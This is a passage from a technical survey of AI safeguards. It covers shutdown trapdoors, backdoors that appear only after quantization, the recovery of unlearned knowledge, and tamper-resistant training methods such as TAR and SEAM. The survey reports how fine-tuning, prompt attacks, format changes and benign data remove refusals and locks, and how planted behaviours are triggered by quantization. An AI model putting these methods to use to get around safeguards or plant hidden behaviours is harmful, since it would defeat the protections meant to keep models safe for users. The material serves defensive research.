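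Zhang and colleagues blame the small size of the edits. Unlearning methods use low learning rates to avoid damaging the model, so most weights stay close to their original values and round to the same levels. They argue that a change must exceed the gap between levels to survive rounding. This is slightly too strong, because a smaller change can still push a weight across a midpoint. But their results do suggest that rounding moves the model back towards the original rather than damaging it at random. In one case, the model's score on news knowledge it was supposed to keep rose from 34.2 to 47.7 after rounding, almost the same as the quantized original's 48.2.

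Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, add that unlearning often works only within a narrow range of weights. If *r* is the list of changes that rounding makes, the loss changes by about

ΔL ≈ *g* · *r* + ½ *r*ᵀH*r*

where *g* is the gradient and H describes how sharply the loss curves. In their measurements the loss for forgetting curved much more sharply than the loss for retained knowledge, so the same rounding did more harm to the forgetting. This fits with the first explanation, because a rough copy of an edit is least likely to work where the edit has to be precise.

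To fix this, Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, which makes larger changes but confines them to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. At four bits, it cut the 75.6 in the table to 16.4 and the 66.0 to zero. But with one unlearning method, the larger changes also lowered the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2, and the results depended heavily on the settings.

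Later methods improve on this somewhat. Wang, Deng and colleagues imitate rounding during unlearning and update only selected layers. In one comparison on the news articles at four bits, their models scored 28.3 for knowledge they should have forgotten, compared with 34.6 for SURE, and retained about as much other knowledge. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its unlearned model scored 5.8 for repeating the articles word for word at four bits, compared with 46.4 for the original model. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method that changes the model's internal vectors. The forgetting largely survived at eight and four bits, with some loss of usefulness at four.

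A shutdown added to a finished model with the smallest possible change could have the same problem, because rounding might undo that change. Late additions aren't always fragile, though, as the fingerprints in *CTCC* show. A developer can keep training on a rare trigger until the intended response is much more likely than any other, with little effect on other inputs. A shutdown triggered by a broad topic is harder to strengthen this way, because it has to replace answers the model already gives. Planting the shutdown during pretraining has a further advantage, since there is no earlier version without it for rounding to restore.

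### Behaviours that appear only after quantization

Many different files round to the same quantized model. In the 4-bit example, a weight can take any value within a range 0.107 wide and still round to the same level. Because billions of weights can vary this way, two files can behave very differently at full precision and still become identical after rounding. Someone can therefore publish a file that behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves once users quantize it.

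Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with several behaviours in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. The one most like a shutdown was refusing harmless requests with a plausible excuse. Two small models, Phi-2 and Gemma-2b, did this less than 1% of the time at full precision and 23 to 39% of the time after quantization with LLM.int8(), NF4 or FP4, another 4-bit format. Egashira and colleagues (2025) extended the method to k-quants. A single Llama-3.1-8B model refused 1.6% of harmless requests at full precision and 21 to 32% after quantization to each of nine k-quant formats.

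Beyond chat models, *AGENTQ* (2026) reports behaviours of this kind in agents that use software tools, with success rates above 76% for all 18 combinations of model and task. Each figure comes from the format in which the behaviour was strongest.

A behaviour built for one quantization format may not appear in another. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, made translation models swap "friend" and "enemy" after 8-bit quantization. In one model, the swap affected 84% of the relevant terms at eight bits, 46% in NF4 and 5% in two other 4-bit formats, so the number of bits alone does not predict whether a behaviour will appear. In another model, the rate fell from 86% at eight bits to about 6% in every 4-bit format.

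Adding random noise to the weights before rounding can disrupt these behaviours. One version of Phi-2 wrote secure code in 98% of tests at full precision but only 18.5% after 8-bit quantization. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the quantized model's rate to 97.5%, with no loss on general benchmarks. Ten times as much noise ruined the model's ability to program. The right amount varies by model, so a user has to find it by experiment.

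Testing the released file therefore does not test its quantized versions. Egashira and colleagues planted these differences on purpose, but the unlearning results show that large differences can also arise by accident. A developer who wants to promise a failure rate below one in a thousand has to repeat the 3,000 or so failure-free tests for each format, which makes about 36,000 tests for twelve formats (the nine k-quants, LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4). The developer also has to check each format for false halts. This is feasible, but it covers only formats that exist at release and copies that nobody has fine-tuned. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour unexpectedly. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) built models that began to advertise a product only after users had trained them on unrelated data.

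### The Self-Destruct trapdoor in other number formats

The Self-Destruct trapdoor depends on number formats more directly than any trained trigger does, because it halts the model by exceeding the largest number the format can hold. Katz and colleagues ran all their tests in BF16, and three common ways of computing attention gave the same results. They expect the trapdoor to work in FP32, the standard 32-bit format, because its maximum is almost the same. This inference is safe because FP32 can also represent every BF16 number exactly. They tested no quantized models and list the interaction with quantization as future work.

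Rounding already has a large effect in BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. In Llama-3.2-1B, a typical planted weight is around 2 × 10¹⁶, assuming each direction spreads evenly over 2,048 entries. Wherever the trapdoor adds a value that large to an ordinary weight of 0.02, rounding erases the original weight.

FP16 uses the same number of bits as BF16 but holds numbers only up to 65,504. Converting the model to FP16 would probably turn the planted weights into infinities. Any prompt, harmful or not, would then produce infinities or NaNs in the altered head. Some older Nvidia chips do not support BF16 in hardware, so a routine user might choose FP16 for convenience and get a model that never works. The trapdoor would still stop harmful requests, but it would also stop all other requests and so fail the other two tests of survival.

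The effect of quantization probably depends on the number format a method uses for its scales and outliers. LLM.int8() keeps outliers in FP16, which cannot hold the planted values. The k-quant formats store their main scales in FP16 too, so a conversion program would have to reject the altered weights, clip them or write infinities. NF4 can store its scales in FP32, so the trapdoor might survive. By a rough estimate, 4-bit rounding would shift each planted direction by about a tenth of its length, with the error scattered over thousands of entries, so harmful and harmless prompts could remain distinguishable. The calculation would still have to run in BF16 or FP32. An integer-only system has no infinity or NaN, so a number that is too large wraps around or stops at the maximum, and the model continues with a wrong value.

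Quantizing the rest of the model would also change the vectors that reach the trapdoor. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell from these vectors whether a model was running at 16, 8 or 4 bits. The classifier was almost perfectly accurate from the first quantized layer and stayed above 80% in the last third of the layers. The vectors differed partly in direction. Because Katz and colleagues calibrated the trapdoor on vectors from the BF16 model, quantization could move some prompts near the threshold across it.

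The closest direct evidence comes from *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), in which AI agents wrote backdoors directly into the weights of models that process images. Some of these backdoors survived both 8-bit and 4-bit quantization. In other models, quantization removed the backdoor but ruined the model. For example, one content filter began to label every input safe. One backdoor in PaliGemma, a model used here to read text in images, worked 96% of the time at four bits and not at all at eight. Quantizing to fewer bits therefore does not always do more damage to a mechanism written into the weights.

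A developer could instead design the trapdoor for FP16. Two numbers of about 256 multiply to more than 65,504, the largest value FP16 can hold, so the destruction factor for Llama-3.2-1B could fall from 10¹⁸ to about 14. Typical planted weights would then be around 0.3, which is large for this model but within its normal range, and much harder to spot than weights of 10¹⁶. Small leftovers from harmless prompts would hardly affect the altered head. However, many programs compute attention scores in FP32 even when the model runs in FP16, and the scores would not overflow there. An operator could also disable the trapdoor without finding it, by loading the model in BF16.

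## How unlearned abilities come back

Rounding a model's weights to four bits can bring back facts that unlearning seemed to have erased, so the weights must still have held them. A shutdown that withholds one ability instead of stopping the whole model, such as a password lock or a halt on one dangerous subject, can have the same weakness. Knowledge is *suppressed* when the weights still contain it but the model no longer uses it, and *absent* when the weights don't contain it. Someone who wants suppressed knowledge only has to get the model to use it again, but if the knowledge is absent, they need texts that contain it to teach the model.

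### Testing with facts left out of the training

A model can give the same wrong answer in both cases, so asking it questions can't settle which one applies. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has really removed that date, nobody could tell from the resulting weights whether the right answer is 1948 or 1949. In symbols,

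I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They collect facts that are no help in guessing one another, apply unlearning to all of them and split them into two groups. Then they retrain the model on the first group and test it on the second. If it answers questions about the second group well, the knowledge must have come from the weights, because the retraining facts didn't contain it.

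They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, retraining on 628 facts and holding out 157. Three sets of facts came from the model's original training: the dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge, and biology and other subjects that stand in for weapons-related knowledge. They tried three unlearning methods. One combines gradient ascent with normal training on other text, another trains the model on wrong answers, and the third, RMU, scrambles the model's internal vectors when the unwanted subject comes up. Their main results cover only versions that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other knowledge. The measure is

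recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

Both accuracies are for the held-out facts. The rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. Because the original model is retrained too, practice with the question format doesn't count as recovery, but lucky guesses still do. If the original model gets 70% of four-choice questions right, a model that knew nothing would get 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean about 62% correct, or roughly four fifths of the original model's margin over guessing.

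Deeb and Roger got a different result with a fourth set of facts, the random birthdays of invented people, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is close to guessing if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. They suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, as in the "wrapper" view described earlier, though they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that handle both images and text: fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much faster than pretrained knowledge. A lock that a developer adds to a finished model is therefore probably easier to remove than the pretrained ability behind it.

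A high recovery rate is strong evidence that knowledge was only suppressed, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it is absent. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tested a hard case in which they taught birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then hid some of those birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test also works poorly for skills such as programming, because practising one task teaches a model to do others. For a locked skill, it is better to compare how fast the model relearns it with how fast a model that never had the skill learns it, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean.

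### How little training it takes

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in 2024 Łucki and colleagues took a model that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method, and restored most of its hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on just ten examples unrelated to the erased subject.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to suppress knowledge of dual-use biology in Llama 3 8B and tested 65 resulting models against 11 attacks. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six changed the model's weights or internal vectors. For five of the methods, the table shows the best version's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons.

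| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

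A developer can't rely on prompts alone to test a lock. With representation rerouting, prompt attacks raised the model's score by two points, while tampering raised it by 40. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step on 64 examples added more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some of these attacks trained on biology papers, so a little of the gain could be new learning, but so few examples can hardly have taught a model most of a subject. TAR held up best, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

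Defences often look stronger in their developers' own tests than in outside tests. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, while outside teams have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps.

Suppressed knowledge can also return by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that recover erased content when users fine-tune them on harmless data that doesn't contain it, and attributes this largely to similar sentence structure. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies networks trained on logical clauses. After one clause was erased, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses moved the weights almost exactly back along the path of the erasure. Routine fine-tuning could therefore restore a suppressed ability without the user knowing it had been suppressed.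 A mechanism that relies on a secret trigger phrase is less exposed to this, because ordinary data doesn't contain the phrase.

Some unlearned knowledge can be recovered without giving the model new information. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that erased facts were often easier to recover with questions that required several steps of reasoning than with direct questions. A lock on a subject therefore has to block indirect questions too.

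### Slower recovery with newer methods

Several methods from 2026 make recovery harder. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a protective step to negative preference optimisation. After relearning from 60 samples, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 36% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly with this step and 63% without it. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that adding its technique to four unlearning methods reduced recovery, whether the later training used the erased facts or ordinary instructions. Recovery still increased as the share of erased facts in the training data grew.

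*BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that did very well on a standard unlearning benchmark but did worse after one pass of training on the erased facts. That result is hard to interpret because a model that had never known the facts would also learn them from such training. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison by training both the unlearned model and a model that never saw the erased material on a tenth of that material, then trying to extract the erased answers from each. With one version of the method, the unlearned model's results stayed close to the other model's throughout the attack. This is more encouraging than a low score before the attack, though it covers only a small amount of retraining.

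A way to tell suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge without attacking the model would help. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) finds that most unlearned models work differently inside from models retrained without the data, even when both are about equally useful. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) propose taking the model's internal vector for a question about, say, Harry Potter and subtracting the vector for the same question with the names removed. These differences point in similar directions for a subject the model knows, but scatter for invented authors that no model could know. The measure separated known from invented subjects in all ten models tested. However, the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world, while the others are about separate people, so some of the scatter may come from the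 questions.

After unlearning, the measure only moderately predicted whether knowledge would return. Its correlation with recovery through examples in the prompt had a magnitude of about 0.5, and the sign of the correlation changed with the type of attack. A developer would still have to attack the model to find out whether the knowledge can be recovered.

### Knowledge the model never learned

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did about as well on general benchmarks as an unfiltered one.

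The team then fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, lasting more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. The test ended at 10,000 steps, after about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so it doesn't show when their resistance would fail. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, because they had no hidden knowledge to uncover. The same text soon disabled circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting.

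Filtered models could still use information in the prompt, and did well on questions when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing general tendencies. Filtering out toxic text did not consistently make models harder to turn harmful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts, found in only a few documents, to explain a laboratory technique, whereas it can be rude or compliant without any special knowledge.

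Teaching a model absent knowledge takes longer than restoring suppressed knowledge, but estimates of how much longer vary widely. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning brought the model's knowledge of biology back to the level of an unfiltered model in 50 steps after RMU and 350 after strict filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a 1.8-billion-parameter model needed only 1.5 times as much medical text to relearn medicine after document filtering as after RMU. Removing individual medical tokens instead of whole documents raised the ratio to 13. Much of the difference probably depends on how thorough the filter is, since document filtering misses the medicine in documents about other subjects.

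Even thorough filtering of pretraining data only makes an ability harder to restore. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the missing virus proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability, though larger models needed more computing. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model against medical knowledge at intervals during pretraining. At one billion parameters, attackers then needed more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's predictions of medical text.

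If a model never learned a dangerous subject, an attacker also has to pay for texts that teach it. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and tests, about a thousand times the roughly $200 estimated earlier for 10,000 steps of computing. An attacker would not need to match that whole effort, but collecting good texts could still cost more than the training itself. When the knowledge is only suppressed, the attacker avoids most of this expense because the model already contains what the texts would have taught it.

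### What a halt leaves in the weights

A shutdown that halts a model affects its abilities even less than unlearning does. Unlearning tries to disrupt the knowledge itself, whereas a halt adds a small gate in front of a working model, and the developer wants every ability to remain outside the trigger condition. Those abilities are therefore much closer to suppressed than to absent. In the earlier example of a single shutdown unit, resetting *w* and *b* restores the whole model without teaching it anything.

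The data needed to remove a shutdown mechanism are also easy to obtain. A model needs texts written by someone else to learn biology it doesn't know, but to stop halting it needs examples of normal answers. If the halt depends on a secret trigger phrase, the model writes such answers itself whenever the phrase is absent. The main obstacle to removal is then not knowing the trigger. This obstacle is small when the model halts on a whole subject, because the halts reveal the subject.

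A developer also cannot filter the training data so that the model never learns to keep going, because models learn this from nearly all text and would be useless without it. Filtering can keep a model from learning one dangerous ability, which may do more good than training the model to halt on the same subject. But the model then lacks that ability from the beginning, so a shutdown mechanism would have nothing to stop.

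A lock can bring a model closer to never having learned an ability. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer for biology, and during training they let labelled biology articles change only those parts. Setting those parts to zero after training removed most of the biology. The resulting model took 350 steps to relearn it, the same number as a model trained on strictly filtered data. The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 5 or 6%. They suggest that a developer could keep the full version for trusted users and give everyone else the reduced one.

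Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, did something similar for individual sources. They trained a one-billion-parameter model in which each source has its own set of removable units, drawn from a shared pool. With the units for the Harry Potter books switched off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as one that had never seen them, whereas an ordinary model lost the effect of negative preference optimisation within ten steps. In a public file, the developer has to delete the units, because anyone could switch them back on. The protection then depends on keeping the deleted weights private, as with AdaLoc, and a single leak would restore the ability for everyone.

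### Could the gate be part of what makes the model useful?

Training spreads most behaviours over many shared weights, so a developer might interweave the shutdown mechanism with useful abilities instead of building it as a separate part. Nobody could then remove one without damaging the other. Abilities do overlap in this way. When Ghosal and colleagues used two common methods to erase single Wikipedia articles from a model, the model lost facts that also appeared in other articles about as fast as facts found only in the target article.

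That experiment tested erasure, though, and someone trying to disable the gate may not have to erase it. Glass and colleagues found that fine-tuned models began refusing again while more than 99% of the edit against refusal was still in place. A model could similarly learn to bypass a gate that is still intact. Interweaving may even make accidental loss of the gate more likely. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that unlearning lasts best when it changes the weights most important to the unwanted knowledge and avoids those important to everything else. Large changes to these generally useful weights can look durable when they aren't. By analogy, a gate built into them would be in the part of the model that ordinary fine-tuning is most likely to disturb.

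No published study has tested an interwoven halt directly. A convincing experiment would start with three copies of one model, one with an interwoven halt, one with a simple halt and one with no halt. People who know the trigger would train each copy to continue on some triggered tasks, using any method they like. Testers would then measure halting and ability on tasks left out of that training.

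The case for interweaving would be strong if every attempt that ended the halts also made the first copy much less capable than the other two, and if restoring the lost ability took about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. If a few dozen steps ended the halts and left the ability intact, the gate was separable from the ability. The interwoven copy would also have to be about as useful as the others before any attack, and TAR's conversation score of 1.2 shows that this isn't guaranteed.

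## Safeguards trained to resist tampering

An interwoven shutdown would have to survive training meant to remove it. Researchers have tried to make two other safeguards, refusals and the suppression of dangerous knowledge, resistant to such training. In most of their methods, the developer simulates the fine-tuning before release and looks for weights from which it fails to remove the safeguard.

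### From task blocking to TAR

In 2022, *Self-Destructing Models* proposed training models to resist harmful fine-tuning, under the name task blocking. The goal was to make a harmful task so hard to teach a model that an adversary would rather train a new one from scratch. Blocking can make the model need more examples, or more computing because it learns more slowly. In a test on a small BERT-style model, a type used mainly to classify text, the method largely kept the model from learning to identify people's gender but still let it learn to identify their professions. Simulating fine-tuning during training was essential to this result, because simply training the model to do badly at the harmful task made later adaptation little harder.

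TAR applies the idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its objective has two levels:

minimise over θ: λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the weights that the developer will release, and attack(θ) is those weights after a simulated attack. E is the average over a set of such attacks. L_TR is low when the safeguard still works after the attack, and L_retain is low when the released model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λs set the balance between these two terms. The inner level is the attack, a training run with its own objective.

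The developer first adds a simple safeguard that scrambles the model's internal vectors for dangerous text. Each update then goes as follows:

1. The program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous text for 64 steps.
2. At intervals along the way, it measures how uncertain the copy is about the next token in a separate batch of dangerous text. It computes the gradient that would make the copy more uncertain.
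3. It goes back to the original weights and computes a second gradient on ordinary text. This one preserves the model's predictions and keeps its internal vectors near their earlier values.
4. It discards the copy and moves the original weights according to the weighted sum of the two gradients.

In the last step, TAR applies the gradient for uncertainty, which was computed on the copy, directly to the original weights, as if the shift caused by the attack didn't depend on their starting values. This is an approximation, since an exact calculation would have to follow the influence of every original weight through all 64 steps.

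Rewarding uncertainty held the attacker back through the whole simulated run. When the developers instead tried to raise the attacker's loss as far as possible, the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

### TAR's results

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports tests of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The post-attack figures are averages over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default.

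| Blocked subject | Original model | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other knowledge, original model | Other knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR resisted tampering far better than RMU but lowered the model's accuracy on other knowledge by almost 11 points on average. A weaker setting for biosecurity kept that accuracy at 62.5%, but accuracy on biosecurity questions after attacks rose to 39.9%.

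In the economics test described earlier, fine-tuning raised the protected model's accuracy in economics from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on biosecurity rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But attacks that failed to recover the blocked knowledge damaged the model's other knowledge. The developers warn that legitimate users must therefore keep blocked material out of their training data, which might be difficult for a biology department.

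TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals. After attacks, the protected model complied with 63.9% of harmful test prompts, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Its conversation score was 6.3 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model. These results are the better guide to shutdown mechanisms, because removing a shutdown mechanism, like removing a refusal, doesn't require restoring missing knowledge.

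### Making harmful training damage the model

SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, aims to make a successful attack ruin the model. Let *g*_a be the gradient on harmful examples and *g*_b the gradient on ordinary ones. By the one-step formula used earlier for triggers, harmful fine-tuning makes the model worse at ordinary tasks if these two gradients point in opposing directions. SEAM trains the model towards this state with the loss

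L = L_ul + αL_up + β cos(*g*_a, *g*_b)

The first term makes harmful answers less likely, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way. The second trains refusals, which also keeps the model stable. Minimising the third term, the trap, exactly would require second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for billions of weights. SEAM instead uses the difference between gradients computed at the current weights and at slightly shifted ones.

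The effect also works in reverse, so a step of ordinary fine-tuning should make harmful answers less likely. Consistent with this, the SEAM model still refused 98% of unsafe requests after fine-tuning on sensitive but harmless prompts, while an unprotected model's refusal rate fell from 100% to 90%. P-Trojan's triggers last for a similar reason, and a developer could try to align a shutdown mechanism with ordinary training in the same way.

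In the test below, the team trained SEAM on half the categories in a collection of harmful questions and answers, then attacked a protected Llama 2 7B with the other half. Harmfulness is the average score from an automatic classifier, and ability is the average score on four general benchmarks.

| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, unprotected | Ability, SEAM |
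|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0% | 3.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% |
| 0.00002 | 27.1% | 11.7% | 51.9% | 49.7% |
| 0.00005 | 78.5% | 1.5% | 50.2% | 47.7% |
| 0.00008 | 79.2% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 37.3% |
| 0.0001 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 33.7% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5% | 0.0% | 48.9% | 26.6% |

The strongest attacks destroyed the model's ability, as the safeguard was designed to ensure. The weakest attack left that ability almost intact and raised harmfulness to 11.7%. This narrowly meets the paper's criteria for a successful attack, which are harmfulness above 10% and ability above 30%.

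SEAM hindered legitimate users less than TAR did. Protected models learned four ordinary tasks about as well as unprotected ones. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the protected models' harmfulness reached 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for unprotected models, and their ability stayed at 50.8%. A user whose data accidentally included some harmful examples would therefore still have a working model.

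The damage deters attackers less than the name suggests, because it ruins only a copy. The developers found a collapsed model extremely hard to restore, but an attacker who still has the original download can start again, having lost only some computing time. Attackers may also be able to avoid the damage, because unless the gradients for two tasks point in exactly opposite directions, some change to the weights improves both. SEAM held up when the attacker also trained on ordinary tasks, but the developers leave to future work attacks designed specifically to get around it.

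### How small changes in a test reversed the verdict

Qi and colleagues recovered most of the blocked knowledge when they repeated TAR's tests. They also repeated the test of RepNoise, a defence that makes a model's internal vectors for harmful requests look like random noise. The original test presented the fine-tuning examples in a fixed order, but they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. Replacing the developers' own training program with a widely used one made attacks on both defences more reliable.

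TAR appeared strong partly because the fine-tuning used to attack it was unstable. The first few steps produced enormous gradients, which probably changed the weights so much that the attack could not recover. When a learning-rate schedule kept the early steps stable, the model regained most of the blocked knowledge every time.

The question format also affected the results. A model trained with an early version of TAR scored about 25% on biosecurity questions in the standard format, roughly what guessing would give. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in its usual chat format and extracted the answers from its free-text replies. Fine-tuning on data that didn't contain the blocked material also restored much of what each defence had blocked, and 100 harmless examples were enough for RepNoise. By Deeb and Roger's reasoning, this means the weights still held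 what had been blocked.

TAR's developers later found two mistakes in their work. Dangerous text had slipped into the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, which explained the weakness in the chat format. A software bug had also overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks presented examples in orders already used in training. After they fixed the bug and retrained the models, resistance held consistently for 500 steps but varied a lot at 1,000. The revised paper claims resistance for hundreds of steps, down from up to 5,000 in the original. Qi and colleagues found that the retrained model no longer had the chat-format weakness but had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

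### A common test for many models

Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to compare 21 models under nine attacks: six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, and one attack that alters the model's internal vectors while it runs. They scored answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which measures how fully and convincingly a response complies with a harmful request. For every model, at least one attack reached a score above 0.74 without exceeding the limit on lost ability described earlier.

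Five of the models were protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, a variant of circuit breaking, kept MMLU-Pro at about 0.45. It reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.26 instead of 0.35, but made almost no difference against harmful fine-tuning.

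The result could depend on the strength of the test attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every version of the defences in this comparison scored at least 0.82. A developer who ran only the weak test would have thought the problem nearly solved. The weak test is still useful for assessing the risk from routine users, whose data may contain a few bad examples.

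Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests. After harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, slightly above the 8-billion-parameter models of the same families. TamperBench's results cover only refusals. They don't cover models like those of O'Brien and colleagues, which never learned a dangerous subject because it was filtered out of their training data.

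An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) report in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attacks without any gradient training succeeded on 16 to 96% of harmful requests to models protected by TAR or SEAM.

### Why resistance fades with more training

A developer has to settle on a picture of the attacker before release, and the attacker can then depart from it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined fifteen defences and found four such pictures:

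- Some defences train the model to withstand any change to its weights or internal vectors up to a set size.
- RepNoise and one other method strip useful information from the vectors for harmful requests.
- TAR and several others simulate a short attack.
- SEAM and a similar method tie harmful learning to a loss of ability.

All of these shape the model around the released weights, and nothing enforces the protection once training has carried the model far from them. A toy example makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose the harmful loss depends on a single weight *w* and equals ½*hw*², so the attacker wants *w* to be zero. The defender chooses only the starting value *w*₀. Each step of fine-tuning multiplies *w* by 1 − η*h*, so after *k* steps

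*w*_k = (1 − η*h*)^k × *w*₀

If the multiplier is 0.99, 53% of the starting distance is left after 64 steps and less than 1% after 500. Doubling *w*₀ delays the attacker by only 69 steps. The losses of real models have plateaus and separate valleys, so a well-chosen starting point can delay the attacker for longer than this. In TAR's experiments, simulating longer attacks produced longer resistance but required proportionally more computing.

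Zloczower and colleagues then tested six of the defences, not including TAR or SEAM, on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six protected models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after fine-tuning, and the unprotected one scored 0.528.

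The count of 72 includes some rises too small to matter, the smallest being 0.02. A defence called VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on Zephyr-7B, though the model's ability score had already fallen from 0.66 to 0.43 before the attack. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose despite VAA, but the strongest attack also cut ability from 0.46 to 0.26, leaving the attacker with a poor model. Other attacks did not reduce ability. With the Vaccine defence on Llama 2, harmfulness at the highest learning rate rose from 0.01 to 0.39 while ability improved. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with one random seed and stopped after three passes, so they can't say whether VAA would have held for longer.

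### What removal costs

Defenders reply that a safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't last. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* accepts that attackers can eventually get around TAR and presents it as a supplement that raises their initial costs. Qi and colleagues agree that higher average costs could have some value, but they tested only the worst case.

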